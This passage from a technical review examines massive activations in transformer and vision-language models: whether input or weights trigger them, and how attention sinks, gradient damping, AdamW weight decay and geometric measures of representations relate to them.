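Image tokens are a harder test of the claim that spikes don't depend on the input, because they have neither a fixed first position nor a fixed vocabulary. Ngnawé and colleagues ran 300 photographs through each of 25 vision-language models and applied the 2024 threshold. Each model was built by connecting an image encoder to an existing language model.

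In ten of the 25 models, image tokens developed massive activations on some or all of the photographs, from 1.7% to 100% depending on the model. Image tokens in the other fifteen never developed them. All 25 models were built on language models that produce massive activations on text, so a model can be capable of producing them without ever doing so on image tokens.

In nine of the ten spiking models, the spikes at image tokens came from a later block than the spikes at text tokens. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text spike appeared at layer 6 and the image spike at layer 16, both in the same channels.

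The original language models already contained the block and trigger direction for the image spikes. Adapting the models to images determined whether any image tokens reached this trigger. Ngnawé and colleagues kept SiLU and computed the trigger direction from the weights, taking only the sign of the spike from a real run. The result had a cosine of at least 0.999 with the eigenvector from the quadratic formula.

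In three of the six language models underlying the spiking models, image tokens passed through one to fifteen other blocks that could have produced a spike but did not. Inspecting the weights can identify such blocks but cannot predict whether they ever will produce one.

The image itself mattered as well. Before the image tokens entered the language model, the ones that would later spike tended to have little in common with the rest of the picture. For each token $x_i$, Ngnawé and colleagues calculated its projection onto the average $m$ of the other image tokens:

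$$p_i = \frac{x_i\cdot m}{\|m\|}$$

In nine of the models, the later spike token was in the lowest tenth on 43% to 97% of spiking images, compared with 10% by chance. The tenth model spiked on only five images, and the token was in the lowest tenth on all five. This weakens *TWEO*'s argument from images, because a patch can be unusual without corresponding to a special word.

Ngnawé and colleagues also swapped the vector of a token that would later spike with the vector of another image token. Swapping them one block before the spike moved the spike to the new position on 63% to 100% of images in nine models, but failed on all three images tested in InternVL3.5-38B. At that stage, the token's vector usually matters more than its position.

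Very small changes to an image could create or remove a spike. In eight models, changing each colour value by at most one of its 256 levels created a spike on 53% to 100% of the eligible images. Ngnawé and colleagues designed these changes to create spikes, but common corruptions such as noise also made spikes appear 3,152 times and disappear 476 times in 12,000 tests. The weights stayed the same throughout, so only the input could have caused these differences.

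To test the trigger itself, they removed the component along the trigger direction $t$ from the vector $x$ that enters the feed-forward block:

$$x' = x-(t\cdot x)\,t$$

Here $t$ has length 1. On unmodified images, removing the trigger direction eliminated the spikes in six of the ten models and made them 45% to 81% less frequent in the other four. Removing a random direction left the spike rate unchanged. Alignment with the trigger is therefore a cause of image spikes.

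Image spikes also depend on the spike at a text token. When Ngnawé and colleagues stopped the token where the image spike would form from attending to that text token, the image spike disappeared on 75% to 100% of images in nine models and on two of three images in InternVL3.5-38B.

### Evidence for plain MLP blocks

The noise test, the Pareto experiment and the vocabulary test all used gated models. Shvetsov and colleagues studied plain blocks, but their results do not settle whether spikes in those blocks come from the weights or the input.

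Tracing the spikes in GPT-nano to a few neurons of the up-projection doesn't establish whether the spikes come from the weights or from the input. Those neurons may respond to almost any token in a certain position, or only to particular tokens.

Shvetsov and colleagues describe the negative weight drift as intrinsic to optimisation rather than data, but they do not say this of the spikes. They trained a five-layer perceptron on random inputs paired with random targets, and its weights still drifted towards negative values with ReLU, GELU and SiLU. They did not test whether the network also developed spikes, and the drift itself cannot produce them.

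Other results suggest that the distinction between capacity and trigger also holds in plain models. Experiments by Tong and colleagues support a role for the weights. The input matters too, because Mingjie Sun et al. (2024) found massive activations at varying patches in two vision transformers with plain blocks. The evidence for language models is weaker. GPT-2's massive activations occur only at the first token, which suggests that position matters, but a vocabulary test would show whether the identity of that token matters too.

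### What "independent of the input" can mean

The phrase can refer to a token's content, its position, or both. The answer differs between kinds of token.

| Spike token | Does content matter? | Does position matter? |
|---|---|---|
| First token in Llama and Qwen | Hardly | Yes |
| First token in the older Gemma models | Yes, it must be BOS | Not tested separately |
| Delimiter | Yes | Yes, usually only the first occurrence spikes |
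| Image token | Yes | Less than the token's vector, in most models |

In Llama and Qwen, spikes at the first token generally don't depend on the token's content. Content does matter for delimiters and image tokens, and for the first token in some Gemma models. Position also matters in text, since the same word can spike at the start and have ordinary activations later.

If spikes depended on neither a token's identity nor its position, every token in the text would spike. The large values would then resemble the outlier dimensions of BERT, which appear across the whole text, and would not be massive activations in the 2024 sense. A complete explanation of massive activations therefore has to include the input, even if only a token's position matters.

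The input affects whether a massive activation occurs more than it affects the activation's size. The weights determine which channels have massive activations and largely determine the ratios between their values, and replacing these values with their averages hardly changes a model's performance. A model can therefore produce nearly the same values in many texts while the input still determines which tokens have them.

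None of these tests shows that spikes are independent of the training data. A trained Qwen model that is fed noise still uses weights it learned from text. Testing for that independence would require training a language model on random tokens and checking whether massive activations develop.

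## Why training produces spikes

A transformer with random weights has no massive activations, so training must create them. The design of the feed-forward block affects how easily a model can produce a large value, but it does not explain why training would make it do so. Researchers have looked for the cause in softmax attention, the gradients that flow back through it, the optimiser, and possible benefits of large activations.

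### An extra key and value

Mingjie Sun et al. (2024) proposed that massive activations help attention heads add a constant to their output. They found that the sink tokens' contribution to a head's output is nearly the same for every token that attends to them, so it works like a bias term. If a model builds massive activations to obtain this constant, it should not need them when the constant is available directly. They therefore gave each head a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$ that do not depend on the text:

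$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\;\;k']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens. When nothing in the text is relevant to a head, the head can attend to $k'$ and receive $v'$.

Adding the extra key removed the massive activations in plain GPT-2 but not in Owen and colleagues' gated LLaMA model, which used the key only in a few early layers. This failure does not refute the bias explanation, because a model that stops using the extra key may still need its massive activations.

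The extra key-value pair is also an imperfect substitute. Owen and colleagues found that, throughout training, GPT-2 with the extra pair scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation. In the LLaMA model, average accuracy on seven tests fell from 50.3% to 49.6%.

### Gates on the attention output

A head could also avoid sinks by reducing its own output. Shangwen Sun et al. (2026) tested this in their 7-billion-parameter model by adding gates that scale the output of attention, following earlier work by Qiu and colleagues. These gates are separate from those in SwiGLU, which all versions of the model kept. Some attention gates depended on the current hidden state, some only on the token's position or embedding, and some were the same for every input.

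| Gate depends on | One gate per | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no gate) | – | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Hidden state | channel | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| Hidden state | head | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| Hidden state | token | 316 | 31.2% | 10.2 |
| Position | not stated | 1,755 | 41.1% | 10.1 |
| Token embedding | not stated | 1,966 | 31.1% | 10.0 |
| Nothing | channel | 1,922 | 42.2% | 10.1 |
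| Nothing | head | 1,884 | 41.3% | 10.1 |
| Nothing | token | 1,797 | 44.3% | 10.2 |

Only gates that respond to the hidden state reduced the largest activation to a few hundred. Shangwen Sun et al. conclude that attention sinks substitute for such a gate. Without one, a head can limit what it passes on only by attending to a token that contributes little.

The SwiGLU feed-forward blocks in these models could still multiply two projections, but they did not learn to produce values in the thousands. A gated feed-forward block is therefore not enough to cause massive activations of that size.

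However, the number of sink heads alone does not predict the spike's size. The single gate per token and the gate based on token embeddings gave almost the same sink ratio (about 31%), but the largest activation was six times as large with the embedding-based gate. Explaining spikes by sinks therefore requires specifying what kind of sink needs a spike.

### Head size and context length

Shangwen Sun et al. argue that sinks need enough dimensions in each head to separate the sink token's key from ordinary keys. They tested this by varying the number of dimensions per head in two sets of models. The first set always had 32 heads, so smaller heads also reduced total attention capacity. The second set had more heads when the heads were smaller, which kept the total at 4,096 dimensions.

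| Dimensions per head | Sink ratio, 32 heads | Largest activation, 32 heads | Sink ratio, fixed total | Largest activation, fixed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 291 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| 16 | 9.8% | 315 | 30.8% | 1,750 |
| 32 | 27.9% | 829 | 41.1% | 1,916 |
| 64 | 37.7% | 2,112 | 44.1% | 2,523 |
| 128 (baseline) | 46.0% | 3,818 | 46.0% | 3,818 |

Larger heads brought more sinks and larger spikes in both sets. But with 8 dimensions per head, the largest activation was four times as large with 512 heads as with 32, so the total capacity of the attention block must matter too. Poor training does not explain the small spikes. A model trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate had a worse perplexity than the model with 32 tiny heads (11.8 compared with 11.3), but its largest activation still reached 1,447.

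The effect of context length is more surprising. Shangwen Sun et al. computed the training loss only on certain positions in each text. If the loss starts at position 1,024, for example, training never directly penalizes poor predictions before that position.

| Positions included in the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1–1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
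| 1–4,096 (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024–5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048–4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048–6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

When the loss left out early positions, most sinks disappeared but the largest activation rose as high as 42,365, eleven times the baseline. Shangwen Sun et al. infer that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction. They do not explain the larger spikes.

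These runs do not settle whether models develop spikes to support sinks. They appear to show spikes without sinks, but the sink ratio was measured on texts of only 64 tokens, and the training loss excluded all positions that early. The models may still have strong sinks in long texts. Measuring attention several thousand tokens into a text would show whether they do.

### Spikes before full-attention layers

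Hybrid models make it possible to see where in a network attention calls for a spike. They use ordinary softmax attention, or full attention, in only some layers and cheaper linear attention in the others. A linear attention layer does not compare a token with each earlier token. It summarises the text so far in a matrix $S_t$ of fixed size, which it updates at every token $t$:

$$S_t=F_tS_{t-1}+k_t^\top v_t$$

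The factor $F_t$ controls how much of the old summary remains. There is no softmax, so the weights don't have to add up to one. If softmax attention causes massive activations, they should appear near the full-attention layers.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in models with five types of linear attention. In each model, the researchers chose the token that received the most attention and followed its largest entry from layer to layer. When one layer in every twelve used full attention, the entry peaked immediately before the full-attention layer in at least 99.4% of cases, compared with about 9% if peaks were placed at random.

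Between peaks, the entry shrank, but less when full-attention layers were closer together. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, Su and colleagues found that its average size between two peaks was 7–27% of the smaller peak with full attention in every twelfth layer, 27–60% in every sixth and 78–93% in every third. In an ordinary transformer, every layer has full attention, and the peaks merge into the long plateau seen in LLaMA2-7B. On this view, models keep a massive activation through the middle layers because the next attention block will need it again.

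Su and colleagues tested whether full attention determines where the peak occurs by training 340-million-parameter models with a single full-attention layer placed early, in the middle or late. The peak moved with the layer. They also found peaks before full-attention layers in 12 released models with up to 397 billion parameters.

Adding output gates to the full-attention layers made the peaks much smaller, though a weak one remained. Removing the gates from the linear layers made the peaks only moderately larger. The peaks also affect performance, since zeroing the four largest entries at the input of each full-attention layer reduced average accuracy by 22% to 64% relative to the intact models.

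The placement experiment is strong evidence that softmax attention influences where spikes form, but weaker evidence about why, because the attention layer could promote a spike either through what it computes or through the gradients it sends back during training. A peak relative to neighbouring layers also need not meet the 2024 threshold.

### Gradients at the sink token

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) proposes the second explanation. A gradient measures how the training loss would change if a number in the model changed slightly, and training uses gradients to adjust the weights. In the forward direction, normalisation hides the size of a massive activation from the next block, but in the backward direction the size affects how much of the gradient passes back through the normalisation step.

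Attention weights carry gradients back to the same tokens from which they carried information forward. Let $a_{ts}$ be the weight that token $t$ gives to token $s$, and let $g_t$ be the gradient at the head's output for token $t$. The gradient at the value vector of token $s$ is then

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,g_t$$

If 1,000 later tokens each give half of their attention to the sink, it receives 1,000 gradients, each weighted by 0.5. Their sum is 500 times the size of a single unweighted gradient if they all point the same way, and about 16 times if they point in random directions. Chen and colleagues call this concentration a gradient sink.

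They measured the first token's gradient at the input to attention in two models they had trained and in four released ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. It was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. Most of the excess came through the value vectors, and some through the keys. None came through the first token's query, because that token can attend only to itself whatever its query is.

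A large activation reduces the gradient that leaves the attention block. If $x$ is the hidden state, $g_y$ the gradient at the output of RMSNorm and $\|\gamma\|_\infty$ the largest learned gain in magnitude, then

$$\|\nabla_x\mathcal L\|\;\le\;\frac{\|\gamma\|_\infty\,\|g_y\|}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}$$

Suppose an ordinary token has a root mean square of 0.2, and a spike token has the same values except for one entry of 2,000 among its 4,096. The spike token's root mean square is about 31, so its limit is about 156 times lower for the same $g_y$, which is enough to offset a gradient 100 times larger. This is consistent with the measurements, in which the attention block greatly amplified the gradient at tokens with massive activations, but the gradient in the residual stream changed little.

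Chen and colleagues tested the explanation with V-scale, a change to the value path that weakens the gradients flowing back through it. Massive activations became much smaller, while attention sinks remained. A control that altered only the backward pass had the same effect. This is the most direct evidence that gradients play a role, because the control did not give attention a new way to compute its output.

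The inequality explains less than this experiment does. It shows that a large root mean square is enough to keep the gradient small, but not that training has to make the root mean square large. It also does not penalize activations that are larger than necessary, so, as McClendon and colleagues point out, it predicts neither a peak nor a decline. Training reduces the loss, not the size of gradients, so the account still lacks a mechanism by which strong gradients make the activation grow.

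The inequality also concerns only the token's overall size. The spike of 2,000 gives the same root mean square as a value of about 31 in each of 4,096 channels. Gradient damping can therefore explain why a sink token becomes large overall, but not why a few channels hold nearly all of its size.

McClendon and colleagues checked the inverse relation between the gradient and the root mean square by removing large channels one at a time from their 51-million-parameter model. The product of the two stayed roughly constant. But the largest channel contributes little to the root mean square in this model, so the test can hardly distinguish an inverse relation from no relation.

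A second, more informative experiment enlarged either the largest channel alone or the top 16 channels together, with the same increase in root mean square, and then continued training for 300 steps. Training removed 73% of the excess when one channel was enlarged and 71% when 16 were, so it seems to control the token's overall size more than the size of a particular channel.

### Weight decay and AdamW

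The optimiser turns gradients into changes to the weights, so it can affect how far a spike grows. Most language models use AdamW, which updates a weight $w$ as follows:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,(\tilde g+\lambda w)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\tilde g$ is the gradient after AdamW has rescaled it, and $\lambda w$ is the weight decay term. Shangwen Sun et al. used $\lambda=0.1$ for their SwiGLU baseline, and its largest activation tripled when they trained it without weight decay.

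McClendon and colleagues took a checkpoint of their small model from near the peak of its massive activation and continued training with and without weight decay. The median activation kept rising without weight decay but fell by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate. The massive activation levelled off at a constant learning rate, so the evidence that weight decay causes a decline is clearer for the median activation than for the massive one.

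They then tried four strengths of weight decay, from 0.05 to 0.4. Stronger decay made the massive activation peak earlier and at a smaller size $m_{\text{peak}}$:

$$m_{\text{peak}}\propto\lambda^{-1/2}$$

Under this rule, quadrupling the weight decay halves the peak. To explain it, McClendon and colleagues consider the weights that write into the spike channel. Let $\|w\|$ be their overall size, which they assume is proportional to the activation $m$ until the peak. AdamW's updates push $\|w\|$ upwards with a strength of $c\,m^q$, where $c$ and $q$ are constants, and weight decay pulls it down with a strength of $\lambda\|w\|$. At the peak the two balance:

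$$c\,m^q=\lambda\|w\|\propto\lambda m\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m_{\text{peak}}\propto\lambda^{-1/(1-q)}$$

The measured exponent of about −1/2 implies $q=-1$, so the upward push is inversely proportional to the size of the activation. Because $q$ comes from this measurement, the scaling rule does not independently confirm the model. However, $\|w\|$ grew with the square root of training time before the peak, which separately supports the model because this is the growth expected when the push is proportional to $1/\|w\|$ and decay is still weak.

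The model does not explain the decline. In the run with $\lambda=0.1$, the size of the weights kept rising from 10.8 to 11.5, while the activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2. These figures imply that the activation shrank from about 45 to 37. These spikes are small, so the scaling rule needs to be tested in a model with activations in the thousands.

AdamW's rescaling helps maintain the spikes. It divides each weight's average gradient by the root mean square of that weight's recent gradients. A tiny gradient that always has the same sign therefore becomes a full-sized update, while one that keeps changing sign mostly cancels out. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the relative growth rate from raw gradients was about 0.0001 for the large channels, far below the weight decay of 0.01. After rescaling, the growth rate exceeded the weight decay for the large channels and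 stayed near zero for random ones.

McClendon and colleagues calculated these rates afterwards from saved checkpoints and a different text collection, so the rates only approximate what happened during training. The rates also overlap between channels that stayed large and channels that later collapsed, so rescaling may explain why large channels survive as a group but not which individual channels survive.

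### Why particular channels become large

AdamW may also explain why spikes sit in single channels. Apart from small effects of normalisation, a transformer could store the same information along any set of directions. Adam-type optimisers rescale each weight's update separately, so they treat individual channels differently from other directions. According to McClendon and colleagues, Elhage and colleagues (2023) ruled out LayerNorm and limited numerical precision as causes of the alignment with channels and attributed it to Adam. Park and colleagues (2025) replaced Adam with an optimiser that does not favour individual channels and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers.

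Adam could fill a gap in the gradient account. Attention could make a token large overall, and Adam could then concentrate its size in a few channels. If so, changing the optimiser might remove massive activations by spreading the sink token's size across more channels, without changing the length of its vector. Comparing the token's root mean square under Adam and the replacement optimiser would test this.

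Chance decides which channels become large. McClendon and colleagues compared models that differed only in their random seed.

| Model | Seed | Three largest channels |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia-410m | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia-410m | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |
| 51-million-parameter model | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| 51-million-parameter model | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |

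Spike channels are stable in a finished model, but the architecture does not fix which channels they are. The three Pythia models have no spike channel in common, and they also differ in the number of spike channels, the layer where these first appear and the position of the sink token. In the default run, the same three channels were the largest from about step 4,000 of 143,000 onward, and they were also the largest in ten unrelated passages.

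The top three channels' share of the sink token's squared length kept rising long after the choice of channels was settled, from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at step 143,000. These channels can also partly replace one another. At step 16,000, removing one of them lowered the average attention weight on the first token by 0.004 to 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

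### Robustness to small changes

Fahradyan and colleagues propose a benefit that does not involve attention. A ReLU neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ switches on or off where $w\cdot x+b=0$. The distance from an input $x$ to this boundary is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|}$$

If one entry of $x$ is very large and the neuron gives it enough weight, $x$ is far from the boundary where the neuron switches on or off. A small change to the input then cannot switch the neuron, and the network behaves more simply around that input. This could make the network harder to mislead with adversarial changes.

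Zeroing the largest activations to test the idea also lowered accuracy. The next table shows how many predictions stayed the same under attack and how many boundaries crossed a small region around the input.

| Network | Unchanged predictions: intact | Largest zeroed | Random zeroed | Boundaries: intact | Largest zeroed | Random zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | 39.8% | 21.9% | 38.8% | 47.6 | 62.0 | 47.2 |
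| Small GPT | 59.4% | 2.0% | 57.3% | 11.7 | 43.1 | 11.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.6% | 1.0% | 6.1% | 2,483 | 3,256 | 2,518 |

The large activations clearly help keep the decision boundaries away from the inputs in these networks. The loss of robustness is harder to interpret, because a damaged network may change its predictions more easily for other reasons.

The theory also leaves out attention and normalisation. In a pre-norm model, raising a spike from 2,000 to 20,000 hardly changes the normalised input, so it cannot move that input much further from a boundary. Robustness might explain why one channel dominates, but not why its values reach the thousands.

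Fahradyan and colleagues found large activations at every token in the small GPT and the Pythia models, a pattern that resembles outlier dimensions more than the rare spikes of LLaMA2. They also trained the small GPT and the vision transformers without weight decay, which itself favours large activations. They leave open what causes the activations and why a few become extreme instead of many becoming moderately large.

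### Application to plain and gated blocks

The explanations based on attention, gradients and the optimiser apply in principle to both gated and plain feed-forward blocks, since none requires a particular kind, but the evidence is uneven. Extra keys and values worked in plain GPT-2 but not in gated LLaMA. Shangwen Sun et al. tested attention gates, head size and context length only with SwiGLU, and Chen and colleagues also used SwiGLU models. The measurements of AdamW's rescaling come from Pythia, which has plain blocks. Adding attention gates or V-scale to a GELU model would show whether they suppress spikes there too.

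The robustness theory fits ungated MLP blocks better than gated ones, because distance from boundaries does not simplify a gated block in the same way. Away from its boundary, a ReLU neuron responds linearly to its input. A SwiGLU neuron multiplies two projections of its input, so its response stays curved even far from the point where its gate closes.

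## Spikes in geometric measures of representations

Some researchers treat the vectors of all tokens in a text as a cloud of points and measure its shape, without looking at individual channels. Shvetsov and colleagues cite such measurements as further evidence that spikes occur in transformer language models generally and don't depend on SwiGLU. Whether the measurements support this depends on how a massive activation changes each measure.

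### Three measures

Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each of $N$ tokens. Its singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ describe how far the cloud extends along a set of perpendicular directions. Maximum explainable variance is the share of the total that belongs to the strongest direction:

$$\mathrm{MEV}=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

Effective rank estimates how many directions the cloud really uses. It turns the singular values into shares and takes the exponential of their entropy:

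$$p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_i\sigma_i},\qquad \mathrm{ERank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big)$$

If ten singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 10.

Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the cloud, even if the cloud is curved. Points along a coiled wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, although the coil extends in three directions. One common procedure, TwoNN, uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points are about equally dense around each location, the ratio $\mu=r_2/r_1$ exceeds a value $x$ with probability $x^{-D}$, where $D$ is the intrinsic dimension. The maximum-likelihood estimate is then

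$$\hat D=\frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\mu_i}$$

In two dimensions, the second neighbour is typically 41% farther away than the first. In twenty dimensions, it is only 3.5% farther away.

### The effect of one massive activation

The squared singular values add up to the sum of all squared token norms. The largest one, $\sigma_1^2$, is the greatest value of $\sum_i (x_i\cdot v)^2$ that any direction $v$ of length 1 can reach. Suppose one token has norm $M$ and the squared norms of the others add up to $R$. Choosing $v$ along the large token already gives at least $M^2$, so

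$$\mathrm{MEV}\ge\frac{M^2}{M^2+R}$$

If one token has norm $M=3{,}000$ and the other 99 have norm 60, then $M^2$ is 9,000,000 and $R$ is 356,400, so one direction accounts for at least 96% of the total squared norm.

Effective rank also falls, by an amount that depends on the formula. Some related measures, such as matrix-based entropy, use squared singular values, which gives more weight to the largest one. The next table assumes that all 100 tokens are perpendicular to each other.

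| Norm of the large token | MEV | Effective rank | Effective rank from squared values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 300 | 20% | 96 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 74% | 77 | 5.9 |
| 3,000 | 96% | 40 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 99.6% | 11 | 1.04 |

A spike that pushes MEV to 96% therefore still leaves an effective rank of 40 under the first formula. Two studies that both report "effective rank" may disagree because only one squared the singular values.

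Longer texts also lower the guaranteed share for the top direction, because more ordinary tokens make $R$ larger. With the same norms, the guaranteed share falls from 96% in a text of 100 tokens to 71% in one of 1,000. Normalisation can remove the spike's effect altogether. RMSNorm with a gain of 1 gives all tokens the same norm, so the perpendicular tokens in the example would have an MEV of 1% after it, whatever the size of the spike.

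A spike token hardly changes the estimate of intrinsic dimension. It is far from all the other tokens, so it is not among the two nearest neighbours of any ordinary token, and the ordinary tokens' ratios stay the same. The spike token's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, at perhaps 3,000 and 3,001, so the logarithm of its ratio is almost zero. Adding it to 99 ordinary tokens raises $N$ by one and leaves the sum nearly unchanged, so an estimate of 20 would rise to about 20.2.

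### Yusupov and colleagues' study of six models

The measurements Shvetsov and colleagues cite come from *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (Yusupov, Antipina and colleagues, 2025), which they list under its earlier title, *From Internal Representations to Text Quality*. Shvetsov and Burnaev worked on both papers, so the two are not independent.

Yusupov and colleagues studied whether geometric measures can be used to judge the quality of a text. They passed human-written and machine-written film reviews and scientific abstracts through six models: Gemma-7B, Gemma-2B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2-0.5B and the diffusion language model LLaDA-8B. They computed eight measures in every layer, including MEV, effective rank and four estimates of intrinsic dimension.

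Yusupov and colleagues report that intrinsic dimension is low in the early layers of every model, peaks in the middle and falls again towards the output. This does not fit Shvetsov and colleagues' description of the result as consistent early-layer spikes in MEV, effective rank and intrinsic dimension. Yusupov and colleagues report large MEV values in the "boundary" layers, at both ends of the network. They show the layer profiles as graphs and do not link the large values to particular tokens.

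The pattern in MEV could still come from massive activations. Yusupov and colleagues took their vectors from inside the feed-forward blocks, after the activation function and before the residual sum. A massive activation should be visible there in the layers where a block writes or cancels it, but not in the layers between, where the residual sum carries it. An and colleagues found spikes in the down-projection inputs in just these early and late layers of LLaMA2-7B. MEV measured on the hidden state should instead stay high throughout the middle layers.

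Even if massive activations cause the large values, the study offers no evidence about whether spikes also arise in blocks without a gate. Five of the six models belong to the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, which all use gated blocks.

For human-written abstracts, the choice of model (Gemma, Qwen or LLaMA) explained 88% to 97% of the variance in each measure, and the text itself explained little. This would be consistent with spikes whose size depends mainly on the weights, but the models also differ in width, training data and the typical size of their activations. Yusupov and colleagues averaged each measure over all layers for this comparison, so the percentages combine layers with and without spikes.

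### Compression valleys

In the hidden state, the effect of a massive activation should last as long as the activation does. Fahradyan and colleagues summarise work by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues on "compression valleys", the low entropy of representations in the middle layers. On this account, the norm of a single token grows until it dominates the others, which creates one dominant singular value and lowers the matrix-based entropy.

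A single spike token can produce such a valley. In the worked example, the effective rank from squared values is 1.4 with the token of norm 3,000 and 99 without it, although the other tokens are unchanged. Low entropy alone therefore does not mean that the model has compressed the information in the text. In a real model, ordinary tokens also share directions, so some compression would remain. Recomputing the measure without the spike token separates the spike's effect from that of the shared directions.

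### GPT-2 and Qwen against Llama and OLMo-2

If massive activations cause the valleys, every model with massive activations should have them. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, seem to have found that some don't. They studied how 25 models represent a word's base form and its grammatical form, and counted the principal components (perpendicular directions ordered by variance) needed to explain between 50% and 95% of the variance in each layer.

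| Model family | Feed-forward block | Number of components across layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | plain | sharp collapse in the middle |
| Pythia | plain | sharp collapse in the middle |
| Qwen2.5 | gated | sharp collapse in the middle |
| BERT | plain | gradual decline |
| Llama | gated | gradual decline |
| Gemma | gated | gradual decline |
| OLMo-2 | gated | gradual decline |

In the first three families, very few components were enough to explain 95% of the variance in the middle layers, and the number rose again only in the very last layers. This drop coincided with very large activations. The largest activation in the middle layers was about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only about 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

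The gate does not explain this division, since both groups contain plain and gated models. Nearly every token in Llama-3-8B's vocabulary develops a massive activation when it is in the first position, so the figure for that model cannot mean that it lacks them.

The choice of tokens is a better explanation. Li and Subramani fed whole sentences to the models but kept only the hidden states of the words they were studying. The standard tokenizers of Llama and Gemma put a BOS token before the text, and BERT's adds a similar marker. In these models, a word is never the first token, so the data exclude any massive activation at the first position. The standard tokenizers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 add no such marker, so a word that opens a sentence is the first token and its massive activation enters the data.

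If ordinary hidden states have a norm of 60 and spike tokens have a norm of 8,000, one spike token in 900 is enough to put 95% of the variance in a single direction. One component can cover all the spike tokens because their hidden states point in almost the same direction.

OLMo-2 fits for a different reason, since Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B even with the BOS token included. Token choice could explain the contrast between Qwen2.5 and Llama, while the contrast with OLMo-2 may reflect a real difference between the models. One could test this by including the BOS token in the Llama data, which should produce a collapse, and by putting a marker before the text in Qwen2.5, which should remove most of its collapse. OLMo-2 should decline gradually either way.

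Li and Subramani's other results also suggest that information survives the collapse. Linear classifiers still identified the grammatical form of English words with about 90% to 100% accuracy in every layer. Even when one direction accounts for 95% of the variance, the remaining 5% can contain all the information a classifier uses.

They did find that steering worked less well in the strongly compressed layers. To steer a word from one form to another, they added the difference between the average hidden states of the two forms. Spike tokens might have distorted these averages. If 1% of past-tense words but only 0.5% of "-ing" forms had a value of 8,000 in one channel, the spikes would add 40 to the difference in that channel, for reasons unrelated to grammar. Repeating the steering without first-position words would show whether spikes affected the results.

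### The broad peak in intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension also changes with depth, but its profile looks quite different from that of a massive activation. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) applied TwoNN to the ESM-2 family of protein models and the iGPT family, which generates images pixel by pixel.

| Model | Parameters | Peak intrinsic dimension | Value after the peak |
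|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 35 million | about 20 | 5 to 7 |
| ESM-2 | 650 million | 25 | 5 to 7 |
| ESM-2 | 3 billion | 32 | 5 to 7 |
| iGPT | 76 million | about 25 | 22 |
| iGPT | 455 million | 28 | 22 |
| iGPT | 1.4 billion | 32 | 22 |

In ESM-2, the peak covers roughly the first third of the network, whereas a massive activation can appear in a single block. The cloud spreads into more dimensions at the peak, but a massive activation raises MEV and lowers effective rank.

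The method Valeriani and colleagues used would hide most massive activations anyway. They took the vectors after a normalisation layer and averaged them over all tokens, so each protein or image became one point. In the largest ESM-2 model, with 2,560 channels, normalisation limits an entry to about 51 before the learned gain. If only one token in 100 has such an entry, it adds about 0.5 to the average. This shift would be nearly the same for sequences of similar length, so it would cancel in the distances between them.

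Intrinsic dimension rises and falls similarly in language models. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports TwoNN estimates for GPT-2 and five other models. The estimates peak between 19 and 22 in all six, although the models have between 768 and 2,048 channels. GPT-2 reaches an intrinsic dimension of around 20 even though Li and Subramani found that very few principal components explained nearly all the variance in its representations. The two results are compatible, because a few distant points can dominate the variance without changing the distances between neighbours.

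### The conflict over vision models

Shvetsov and colleagues also conclude that early-layer spikes are a property of language models rather than of the transformer's MLP block. They compared the range of down-projection inputs across layers, and the largest range stood out far more from the median in GPT-2 and BERT-base than in four vision models, including the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Yet Mingjie Sun et al. (2024) and Fahradyan and colleagues found massive activations in vision transformers.

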